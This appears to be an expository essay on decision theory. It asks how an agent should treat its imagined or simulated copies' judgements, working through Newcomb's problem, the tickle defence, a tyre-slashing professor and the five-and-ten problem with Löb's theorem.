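# What an agent should make of the beliefs of its imagined and simulated copies about the best action

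## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. On most accounts, it compares its options by supposing that it takes each one and working out what would follow. The agent in each supposition is an imagined copy of the real one. If the real agent knows that it always does what it judges best, then each imagined copy seems to have judged its own act best, including the copies that do something foolish. The agent then has to decide what to make of these opinions.

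Taken at face value, they support the following argument, in which *a* can be any act open to the agent:

1. I always take the act I judge best.
2. Suppose I take act *a*.
3. Then the copy of me who takes *a* judged *a* to be best.
4. I am a good judge of such things, and the copy is a version of me.
5. So *a* is probably a good act.

The same reasoning applies whichever act *a* is. Suppose the options are drinking a cup of coffee and pouring it into a piano, and the agent is right nine times in ten when it judges an act best. On the supposition that it drinks the coffee, drinking is best with probability 0.9. On the supposition that it pours the coffee into the piano, pouring is best with probability 0.9. These figures are consistent because each holds only under its own supposition, but they don't help the agent choose, since both options get the same probability. If the agent drops the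 suppositions and keeps the conclusions, it has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 0.9 in each of two claims that cannot both be true. This is incoherent, because credences in incompatible claims may not add up to more than 1.

Few writers have addressed this argument directly. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains most plainly what is wrong with it, using the example of a professor who imagines slashing his own tyres. The post argues that a choice does not become wise merely because we suppose that a wise agent made it. Most of the other relevant work is by philosophers and computer scientists who were writing about supposition, prediction or causation, and applying it to the copy takes some effort.

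### How much the belief counts, and whose it is

One question is how much weight the agent should give its copy's belief about the best action. The agent could treat that belief as it would a competent adviser's opinion, disregard it, or accept the supposition as fair only if the copy agrees with the agent.

The other question is whether the copy's belief is the agent's own, so that the agent learns something about itself by finding out what the copy thinks. The answer affects how much weight the agent should give the belief. If a friend with a good record recommends *a*, the agent gains evidence, because the friend may have seen something that the agent has not. But if the belief is the agent's own, the agent has already used whatever grounds it had for it and cannot count them again. And if the agent in fact thinks *a* is a bad idea, it would be mistaken about its own mind if it took the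 copy's opinion to be its own.

It also matters whether the copy exists. A copy that is only imagined has never observed or calculated anything. The agent supplied the copy's beliefs, and can learn from them only what follows from its own assumptions. A simulation is an actual run of the agent's decision procedure, by the agent or by someone else, such as a predictor who wants to know what the agent will do. A simulated copy that favors *a* has actually weighed the options, so the agent can learn something from its conclusion, just as people learn from running a long calculation even though the answer already followed from the inputs.

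The last distinction is between beliefs about the world, such as "coffee ruins pianos", and beliefs about one's own choice, such as "I am going to drink the coffee". If an agent always does what it judges best, it is close to a truism about its choices that if it takes *a*, it will have judged *a* best. The argument becomes dangerous when it infers from this that *a* will turn out well, which is a claim about the world.

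The philosopher Isaac Levi would object at an earlier step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction: while an agent is making up its mind, it has no credences about which act it will perform. James Joyce, who defends a causal theory of choice, answers that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. He adds that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit those probabilities to the evidence of her past behaviour. The agent can therefore state the argument in terms of probability if Joyce is right but not if Levi is, and Joyce's view leaves the question of weight open.

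### Conditioning and intervention

The argument about the copy works under only one of the two standard ways to suppose an act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Imagine a woman who believes this. For her, not smoking and not getting cancer has a value of 0, smoking without cancer 1, cancer without smoking −10, and smoking with cancer −9, so smoking adds one point whether or not she gets cancer. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not, because smoking is a sign of the gene.

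The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about. *Conditioning* means revising one's credences as if one had learned that the act takes place. Formally, the credence in a state S given an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

The woman's expected utility conditional on smoking is (0.8 × −9) + (0.2 × 1) = −7. Her expected utility conditional on not smoking is (0.2 × −10) + (0.8 × 0) = −2. So she abstains, although she is sure that smoking does no harm.

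*Intervention* means setting the act directly and leaving its causes unchanged. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the procedure using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent finds the point that represents its act, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value, and follows the remaining arrows to work out the effects. In the woman's case, the gene is a cause of the act, so the intervention doesn't change it. Her credence in cancer therefore has the same value, *c*, whichever act she supposes. Smoking has an expected value of 1 − 10*c* and abstaining has one of −10*c*, so smoking is better by one point for every value of *c*.

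In the agent's case, its judgement takes the place of the gene. The agent's evidence leads to a judgement, and the judgement leads to an act. An agent that conditions on taking *a* follows the five-step argument, reasoning that it took *a*, so it judged *a* best, so the evidence must have favoured *a*. An agent that intervenes removes the link between its judgement and the act. It imagines taking *a* with its judgement unchanged, so it can't infer from the act that it judged *a* best.

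*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses the same mistake in sequence models, machine-learning systems that predict the next item in a series and can act on their own predictions. When a hidden factor influences both the system's act and what it will observe next, a system that conditions on its own act mistakes the act for evidence about that factor. The paper calls this self-delusion, and treating the act as an intervention avoids it. When the system can observe the factor, conditioning and intervention give the same prediction. Intervention requires knowing the causal structure, though, in order to know which arrows to cut.

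Conditioning on an act can also make it look worse. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent concludes that it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so it may rank the inferior act higher. Soares and Fallenstein argue that conditioning brings in correlations with possible causes of the act that have no bearing on what the act would achieve. The case also exposes a gap in the five-step argument, which assumes that a copy that does something strange knew something, and ignores the possibility that it malfunctioned. An agent with strong independent evidence against *a* has reason to favour the second explanation.

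Ordinary speech allows both ways of supposing. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people talking on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, she would die. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Neither seems to say anything false. The first speaker holds fixed that there is no net, while the second holds fixed her own wish to live. Gallow is writing about what such conditionals mean, not about deliberation, but the second speaker reasons in the same way as the agent who trusts the copy. Each assumes that she would act sensibly, and so supposes that the facts are such as to make the act sensible.

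Someone deciding whether to jump off a cliff should not suppose that she would have a parachute if she jumped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, and adds that a person who prefers vanilla should not imagine that she would prefer chocolate if she chose it. The second example is about desires, but extending the advice to beliefs is only a short further step, since imagining new reasons to think the chocolate better would distort the comparison just as imagining a new taste for it would.

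### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have mostly debated conditioning and intervention through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent knows that it faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. It also knows that a reliable predictor has already guessed its choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone.

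| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should take the act with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. If the agent is 95 per cent confident that the predictor is right, taking one box has an expected value of $950,000 and taking both has an expected value of $51,000, so EDT recommends taking one.

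*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should take the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent cannot now change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

There is still no consensus after more than fifty years. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) traces the disagreement to whether the act changes the agent's belief about the hidden state, here the contents of the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sorts decision theories by what they condition on and what they intervene on, and notes that the choice matters most when an agent can learn something about itself from its own act. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, think much of the dispute is misplaced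 and depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

One can accept EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem and still reject the five-step argument. In Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about the box because a predictor studied the agent and filled the box based on its prediction. The five-step argument instead treats the act as evidence because the agent is supposed to be a good judge, but the agent already has access to its own judgement.

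Ellery Eells built a defence of EDT on this sort of self-knowledge. Suppose the cancer gene works by producing an urge to smoke. A woman who notices the urge already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable urge, or "tickle", that carries all the evidence. Applied to the copy, the defence would mean that the weight an opinion deserves depends on whose it is, so an agent that knows what it thinks of *a* has nothing further to learn from a copy's high opinion of it. David Lewis and John Pollock object that some agents lack the required self-knowledge, and Paul Horwich objects that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. The copy raises a separate difficulty, because an agent that always does what it judges best, and knows that it judges *a*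 to be bad, can be certain that it will not take *a*. P(*a*) is then zero, and the formula for conditioning on *a* divides by zero.

### Agents inside their own models

Some agents never face this problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment.

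When Alexei asks what would happen if he pressed left, he puts "left" into the function and reads off the result. However good a player he is, his model covers only the game and not him, so it contains no copy of him that decided to press left and whose opinion he could consult. Emmy, by contrast, is part of her own model. If she supposes that she takes *a*, her model has to include something about the person who took it and how that person came to do so, and her own good judgement could be part of the explanation.

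Intervention lets Emmy treat her act as if she were Alexei, but she must first decide where to cut the causal chain leading to it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of an agent would not contain its act as a basic item, because the act arises from many transistors or neurons. If Emmy cuts just before her hand moves, her copy shares her judgement but its hand moves contrary to it. If she cuts further back, between her evidence and her judgement, the copy does judge *a* best, but no evidence led it to that judgement. Where she cuts determines whether the copy still shares her beliefs, but either way its act gives her no reason to think well of *a*.

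Formal models of artificial intelligence divide in the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is in Alexei's position. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a "Cartesian dualist" that takes itself to act on its environment from outside, and studies variants that explain the agent's acts by the same rules as its observations. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) are in Emmy's position. They predict their own acts along with everything else, so an act can be evidence about the environment, which leads them to reason in the manner of EDT. Modeling themselves also helps them predict others who think as they do. An agent that refused on principle to learn anything from its own acts would be safe from the five-step argument, but it would lose this advantage.

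## A professor who imagines slashing his own tyres

A sensible professor wonders what would happen if he slashed his own car's tyres. He would never do that without a reason, so he concludes that if he did it, he must have had an excellent one. Perhaps he badly needed an excuse for not turning up somewhere. Slashing the tyres looks like a good idea in that imagined situation, although ordinarily it would only damage his car. He reasons like Gallow's speaker on the rooftop, who assumes that she would still be sensible and imagines the facts being different so that her action makes sense.

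The example comes from *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post from around 2021 by a software engineer who writes as JoshuaOSHickman. Most of the post concerns agents that act on proofs about themselves. Such agents can be misled by spurious counterfactuals, which *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, defines as wrongly low evaluations of an act that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. The professor's case involves no proofs, but it suggests that an agent reasoning with probabilities gets into similar trouble once it has noticed that it makes good decisions. The post's remedy is code that fixes the copy's choice in advance. The post assigns no probabilities to the professor's case, but adding some makes the mistake easier to find.

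### Working the example with numbers

Suppose that each day has a 0.001 probability of an emergency in which slashing the tyres is the right thing to do. In an emergency the professor always slashes them. On other days he slashes them by mistake with probability 0.0001. Slashing is worth +100 in an emergency and −50 otherwise, and leaving the tyres alone on an ordinary day is worth 0.

The probability that he slashes at all is

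P(slash) = (0.001 × 1) + (0.999 × 0.0001) = 0.0010999,

so the probability of an emergency, given that he slashes, is

P(emergency | slash) = 0.001 / 0.0010999 ≈ 0.91.

The expected value of slashing, conditional on slashing, is therefore about (0.909 × 100) + (0.091 × −50), or +86. If he leaves the tyres alone, he can be sure there is no emergency, because in an emergency he would have slashed them, so the expected value is 0. An agent that followed EDT and used only these figures would slash the tyres.

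The arithmetic is correct. A neighbour who knows the professor's habits and sees him slashing his tyres should be 91 per cent confident that something serious has happened. But if the professor acts on the same figure, it stops being true of him. He has a good record because he slashes only when he has a reason, and acting on the calculation would mean slashing without one. He could reason this way every morning, so he would slash on ordinary days too, with a probability near 1 instead of 0.0001. Slashing would then reveal nothing about emergencies, the probability of one would fall back to 0.001, and the expected value of slashing would drop to −49.85.

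The argument also misleads only very sensible people. With these payoffs, slashing has a positive conditional value as long as the probability of an emergency, given slashing, is above one third, which requires the professor to slash by mistake on fewer than about one ordinary day in 500. A more careless man who supposed that he had slashed his tyres would infer that he had probably done it by mistake.

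Intervention gives the right answer. The professor keeps his credence in an emergency at 0.001 whichever act he supposes, so slashing has an expected value of −49.85. Leaving the tyres alone is better unless leaving them alone in an emergency would be worth less than −49,850, in which case he should slash them every morning as a precaution. Defenders of EDT, however, think he can get the right answer without giving up conditioning.

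### The tickle defence

The professor has left out something he knows. He has looked around and perceives no emergency. In the example he never overlooks one, so

P(emergency | slash and no emergency perceived) = 0,

and the expected value of slashing falls from +86 to −50. If he slashed now, it would be one of his mistakes. He is still conditioning on his act, as EDT tells him to, but he is conditioning on the rest of his evidence as well.

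His eyesight need not be perfect for this to work. Say that he overlooks one emergency in a hundred and then behaves as he would on any other day. Having perceived nothing, he has a credence of about 1 in 100,000 that there is an emergency. Supposing that he slashes does not change that credence, because he is as likely to slip on a day with an overlooked emergency as on a day without one. Philosophers say that his perception *screens off* the emergency from the act: once he has taken account of what he perceives, the act adds no information. If S is the state of the world, A the act and T what the agent knows about his own reasons, then

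P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

The tickle defence works in this way, with the professor's perception in place of the smoker's urge. Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed the defence in the early 1980s. An agent may not feel a tickle, but as *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains, Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a special kind, a "metatickle", which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause leads a rational person to an act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this about herself. If so, once she knows what she believes and wants, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Jeffrey's version uses the credences and desires that the agent has when deliberation ends, because she acts on those.

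Eells had also assumed that the hidden cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are correlated overall but independent given the cause. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption.

The professor easily meets Eells's conditions, because an emergency can lead him to slash only through what he perceives, and he knows what he perceives. The defence also shows where the argument about the copy fails. A copy that slashes because it has seen an emergency does judge slashing best, but the professor knows he has seen no emergency. The only copy that fits his evidence slashes by mistake. It doesn't judge slashing best, so he has no such judgement to defer to.

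### Objections to the defence

David Lewis conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also serve people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that a comparison between decision theories should use the best version of each, and that CDT is demanding too, since the agent must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. That is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it is little help to a professor who must decide without being sure what is influencing his choice.

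Suppose again that he consciously overlooks one emergency in a hundred, but that some part of him registers those emergencies and makes him slash every time. His mistakes on ordinary days are as rare as before. If he supposes that he slashes while consciously perceiving no emergency, the probability of an emergency rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 9 per cent, and the expected value of slashing is about −36. Slashing is still a bad idea, but what he knows of his reasons no longer screens off the emergency from his act.

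*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* states the requirement that this professor violates. An agent may think that her choices sometimes fail to produce the corresponding acts, but she must take any such tendency to be symmetric. Her self-knowledge screens off the state from her *choice*, but it screens off the state from her *act* only if her slips do not depend on the state. Huttegger says that an agent who violates this requirement does not see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts. She has to regard herself partly as an outside observer would. Huttegger takes this to be the limit of the tickle defence.

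Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would always produce the self-knowledge that Eells and Jeffrey relied on. Huttegger sets out Skyrms's argument using Newcomb's problem. An agent deliberates gradually, growing more confident that she will take whichever option currently has the higher conditional expected value. She starts out undecided, and one box looks better, so she leans towards it. But the surer she becomes of what she will do, the less evidence her act gives her about the prediction, and the case for one box weakens. With the usual prizes, the options have equal conditional expected value when her credence in the million is only 0.001 higher if she supposes that she takes one box than if she supposes that she takes both. Deliberation then stops, leaving her almost certain that she will take one box, although her act is still slightly informative about the prediction.

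Huttegger answers that she has no good reason to stop thinking while act and state remain correlated. If she goes on examining her attitudes, the correlation keeps weakening, taking both boxes comes to look better than taking one, and she ends up certain that she will take both. In his model, a small shift towards independence between act and state is enough to move her out of Skyrms's state of indecision.

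Even full independence may not be enough, according to *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. It is enough in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque box contains. In other problems the best act depends on the state. The professor, for example, does better to slash his tyres in an emergency and worse to do so on an ordinary day. In Huttegger's simplest model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's credences in the million conditional on each act converge to one half. Huttegger notes that this value is an artefact of a simplifying assumption, but it doesn't affect which act is best there. If the professor's conditional credences in an emergency converged to one half, slashing would have an expected value of +25 even though it was no evidence of an emergency. His credence needs to be accurate as well as independent, and he makes it accurate by checking for emergencies,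 not by thinking about what he is going to do.

### When slashing has probability zero

Under the tickle defence, slashing had a value of −50 only because the professor sometimes slashes by mistake. The table shows what happens as he becomes more reliable, again assuming that he never overlooks an emergency.

| Probability of slashing by mistake on an ordinary day | Value of slashing, ignoring what he perceives | Value of slashing, given that he perceives no emergency |
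|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −36 | −50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +25 | −50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +86 | −50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +99 | −50 |
| 0 | +100 | undefined |

In the last row, the professor slashes his tyres only when he perceives an emergency. If he is certain of that rule and certain that he perceives no emergency, his credence that he will slash them is zero. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* allow conditioning only on something with a credence above zero, so he cannot condition on slashing them. The defence therefore does not cover a professor who is perfect and knows it, though it works for one who is almost perfect.

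One repair, which Huttegger uses in his model of deliberation, is to take a limit. When an act has probability zero, he uses the value that the conditional credence approaches as the act's probability shrinks towards zero. With the table's numbers, slashing then comes out at −50. But the result depends on what could cause the act. Suppose that, on a day when he perceives nothing, the professor could slash either through a random slip or because he had unconsciously registered an emergency. If both are equally likely, the credence in an emergency given that he slashes stays at one half however small their probabilities become, and slashing comes out at +25. An agent that is certain it will not do something would then be judging the act by its theory of how it might malfunction, much like Soares and Fallenstein's agent with its cosmic rays.

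A forum post, *A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, proposes changing the agent instead, by adding a clause to its decision procedure that can make it do something foolish. The clause is meant to keep the supposition "I do action s" plausible even when s is a bad idea, so that the agent cannot consistently dismiss it before the procedure has finished. The post's example is a walker in a park who considers spontaneously jumping into the lake. The professor's random mistakes have the same effect. Both arrangements make the comparison between actions well defined, but they also mean that the walker occasionally jumps into the lake or the professor slashes his tyres.

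Intervention avoids the difficulty because it does not divide by the probability of the act. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes how causal theorists, following Lewis, usually fill in the details. The nearest possible world in which the professor slashes his tyres is just like the actual one until shortly before he does it. If the past and the laws of nature ruled the act out, a small violation of those laws then lets it happen. The copy in that world has perceived no emergency, and slashing is worth −50 however reliable the professor is.

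Holding the past fixed also causes a problem, which Kment illustrates with a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything he does. He can raise his arm or leave it down, and either choice is a bet on the proposition that the past and the laws determine that he will not raise it. If he raises his arm, he wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. If he leaves it down, he wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. He knows that the proposition is true if and only if he leaves his arm down, so he is certain to lose $1 by raising it and to win $1 by leaving it down. Yet if he keeps his credence in the proposition the same for both options, raising his arm looks better by $9.

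Kment concludes that agents should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond their influence determine what they do, follow CDT on the opposite assumption, and weight the two results by how likely they think each assumption is. This works well for Ahmed's bet. But a professor who is certain of his evidence and of his rule seems to have to rely entirely on EDT, under which the value of slashing his tyres is undefined.

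Most people can ignore the problem because nobody is that sure of himself, but a computer program that can read its own source code might be.

### When another version of oneself knows more

An agent should sometimes defer to another version of himself. Suppose the professor wakes up and finds a note telling him to slash his tyres, which he wrote last night for reasons he has forgotten. Suppose also that the emergencies are not visible from the driveway (he might have learned that someone plans to use his car in a robbery). As with slashing in the original example, he always writes such a note in an emergency and otherwise does so with probability 0.0001. Given the note, the probability of an emergency is 0.91 and the expected value of slashing is +86, the same as before, but this time he should act on these figures.

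In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Frank Ramsey similarly distinguished an agent's present point of view from her later ones. He held that an agent's present choice is irrelevant, for her, to any past event, though other people or her later self can treat it as a sign of the past. If the professor remembers slashing his tyres yesterday but not why, he can reasonably infer that there was probably an emergency. Huttegger's position is weaker than Ramsey's, because he allows that an agent's act can be evidence about the past even for her when hidden factors influence what she does.

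Sometimes even an imaginary self's advice seems worth following. Kment reports an argument, which goes back to Nozick, for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whether it held the million or nothing. So you know what your better-informed self would choose, and it seems plausible that you should choose the same. Defenders of EDT have to reject this argument, since EDT recommends taking one box. But the argument avoids the professor's mistake, because the better-informed self is in your actual situation and knows more about it, and you can work out its advice because the advice is the same whatever the box holds.

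The professor can try the same test. He would slash his tyres if he knew there was an emergency, and would not if he knew there was none. His better-informed self's advice therefore depends on the fact he is unsure of, so he has to fall back on his own credence that there is an emergency, which is tiny. The original argument is based only on the advice of the self who recommends slashing, and it assumes the emergency that would make that advice right.

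The condition for legitimate deference can be put as follows. Let B be the fact that another version of the agent judges an act best, let K be everything else the agent knows, and let S be the state of the world in which the act is a good one. The agent must have learned B in some way other than by supposing that he performs the act, and B must tell him something that K does not:

P(S | B and K) > P(S | K).

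Last night's note meets both requirements. If the professor had written it because of a warning light that he now knows to be faulty, he would still have learned his earlier opinion, but K would screen it off, so the note would give him no evidence about the best action. The imagined copy's opinion fails because he knows it only by supposing the act. The case of the professor who unconsciously registers emergencies is less clear. If he merely supposes that he slashes, he learns nothing, but if he notices his hand already moving towards the knife, he has made an observation. It raises his credence in an emergency to about 9 per cent, which is too low to justify slashing but high enough to justify looking around again.

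## The five-and-ten problem, where an agent proves that its worse option is best

A computer program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its only goal is money. It has all the relevant information, including its own source code, and it acts on what it can prove. Like the perfect professor, such a program can sometimes rule out one of its own acts with certainty, and this can lead it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant show how with two short programs, the agent A and the universe U, which pays out according to what A does.

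```
A():
    search for a long time through possible proofs
    if one proves "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
       for some x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 5:  return 5
    if A() = 10: return 10
```

The payoffs x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. A standard programming trick called quining lets each program refer to the source code of both. The agent takes the $5 if it has a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. The design looks safe because the $5 doesn't pay more.

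A simpler agent would study only U, substituting different programs for A. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that this would give the right value for each option. He nevertheless studies agents that reason about their own output and so, like Emmy, treat their own choice as one more fact about the world. He wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves in their surroundings, an ability that an agent facing a predictor may need.

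### The proof

The problem comes from the arrow in the code. In classical logic, "P → Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true. Ordinary conditionals don't work this way. Gallow assumes that "if P were so, Q would be" and "if P were so, Q would not be" cannot both be true as long as P is possible.

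Let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that 5 pays more than 10, and takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
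7. So the agent finds a proof and takes 5.

Steps 1 to 5 only trace what the two programs do, and the agent's formal system can carry them out. They do not establish S, because they start by supposing that it has a proof. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes the gap. It states that if a suitable formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", the system also proves P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

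□(□P → P) → □P.

The theorem is surprising because one might expect a system to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. Its proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. The system can verify that L has a proof, and L states that P follows from this, so the system can prove P. By assumption, the system has also proved "if P is provable, then P". So if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the reasoning is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

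The agent's search has a time limit, so step 2 requires it to find the proof before it stops looking. Demski and Garrabrant say that the agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, so more thinking doesn't correct the mistake. S is true, and the agent's proof of it is valid. The mistake is using S to compare the options, since its second half is true only because the agent takes the $5. This makes S a spurious counterfactual, because the low value it gives the $10 is self-fulfilling.

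### Why the search favours the $5

The same argument does not work for the $10, though several readers raised the possibility in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum version of the same material. Let T be the statement "if the agent takes 10 it gets 10, and if it takes 5 it gets 0". The agent takes the $10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5, and a proof of T rules out such a proof only if the formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the step from "T is provable" to "the agent takes 10" fails.

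The code is biased towards the $5 because it acts on a proof in one direction and falls back on the $10 otherwise. Removing that bias does not make the agent safe. If it looks for any proof of the right form and takes whichever act the proof favours, its choice depends on which proof it finds first. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, since the non-spurious proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows that such an agent can find the spurious proof first if the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A non-spurious proof has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never gets that far. If the calculation instead ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might correctly take the $5 on the basis of a spurious proof.

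Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how the order matters in a simple model. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement is provable. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which it can prove "if I take this act, I get this payoff". It then takes the act with the highest of these payoffs. His theorem implies the following results when the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties are broken in favor of taking the $10.

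| Payoff checked first for taking the $10 | Payoff checked first for taking the $5 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0 | 5 or 10 | $5 |
| 5 or 10 | any | $10 |

If the agent ever proved that it would not take an act, it could prove any payoff for that act, and would keep whichever it checked first. The first payoff on each act's list is in effect the agent's opinion of that act once it has ruled it out. If that payoff is low, the agent leaves the act alone and its proof stands, whereas a high payoff would lead the agent to take the act, which would make the proof false. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search order guaranteed to find the best act in every universe of this kind is the most optimistic one, which starts with the best possible payoff for every act.

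Programmers could get the search order wrong without noticing because, as Demski observes in the comments, people who build theorem provers don't usually think of it as affecting which theorems are true. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) suggested that an agent should dismiss "if P, then Q" if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false. Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, replied that he could defeat such a criterion by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

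### Is this the professor's mistake?

An agent that overestimates an act tends to discover the mistake by acting on it, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because the agent avoids the act. The professor overestimated how good it would be to slash his tyres, which he would normally never do. If he acts on this opinion, he slashes them on an ordinary day and finds out that it was a bad idea. The agent in the five-and-ten problem underestimates taking the $10, so it leaves the $10 alone and never finds out what would have happened.

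The copies also differ in whether they are possible. A professor who slashes his tyres is unusual but possible, so one can sensibly ask what he was thinking. Once the agent has proved that it takes the $5, supposing that a copy takes the $10 contradicts the proof. Conditional probability is undefined for such a copy, as it was for the perfect professor. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that the copy judged the $10 best, that it judged the $10 worst, and that it gets any payoff one likes.

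*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* nevertheless presents the two mistakes as closely related, and a tempting argument would connect them. The agent knows that it always takes the act with the highest payoff. Suppose it has worked out the payoff of every act except X. If it takes X, then X must have the highest payoff. So the agent concludes, without examining X, that X pays more than every other act.

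The story describes the professor well, but the proof works differently. It assumes that S is provable and derives what the agent will do. It never assumes that the agent takes the $10 and then looks for an explanation. The story also makes an untaken act look good, whereas S makes one look bad.

An agent cannot conclude that the $5 pays more just because a copy of it takes the $5. From its source code, it can infer that such a copy has found a proof that the $5 pays more, but to accept that result it would have to assume that its proofs are correct. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove that a statement is true if provable only when it can already prove the statement itself. The agent can infer even less from a copy that takes the $10, because that copy has merely failed to find a proof in favour of the $5.

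Both mistakes involve the agent's knowledge of how its judgement leads to its act. The professor uses that knowledge to infer a good reason from an act, and the agent uses it in step 2 to infer an act from a proof. But steps 1 to 7 don't involve the copy's belief about the best action, so an agent that had resolved never to trust an imagined copy could still take the $5.

People don't have this difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She may conclude that she would have to be blind. This is a strange belief about her imagined copy, but it is harmless because she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. The formal agent has an equally strange belief about the better option, which keeps it from taking that option. One reader, Ian Televan, suggested that people manage by being "selectively blind"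 to the inconsistency. Demski agreed that many share this intuition, and said that the hard part is stating precisely what to be blind to.

### Uncertainty and exploration

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem often persists even though no real agent is certain of what it will do. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still construct the spurious proof for the case in which it does. Doubts about its hardware don't help either, because they put it in the same position as the agent in the cosmic-ray example.

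A commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, who writes as Gurkenglas, made a more promising suggestion. Suppose that the agent chooses probabilities for its two acts and never sets either of them to zero. If *p* is the probability of taking the $10, an agent that favours the $5 sets *p* to a tiny number ε. The agent looks for a proof that its payoff is some linear function of *p*, which means that the graph of the payoff is a straight line. The spurious proof would have to show that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 0, so the agent would favour the $5 and expect

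(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε.

But the universe really does pay $10 for the $10 bill, so the agent would get

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε.

The statement is now false if the agent acts on it. Step 5 fails, and Löb's theorem has nothing to work with.

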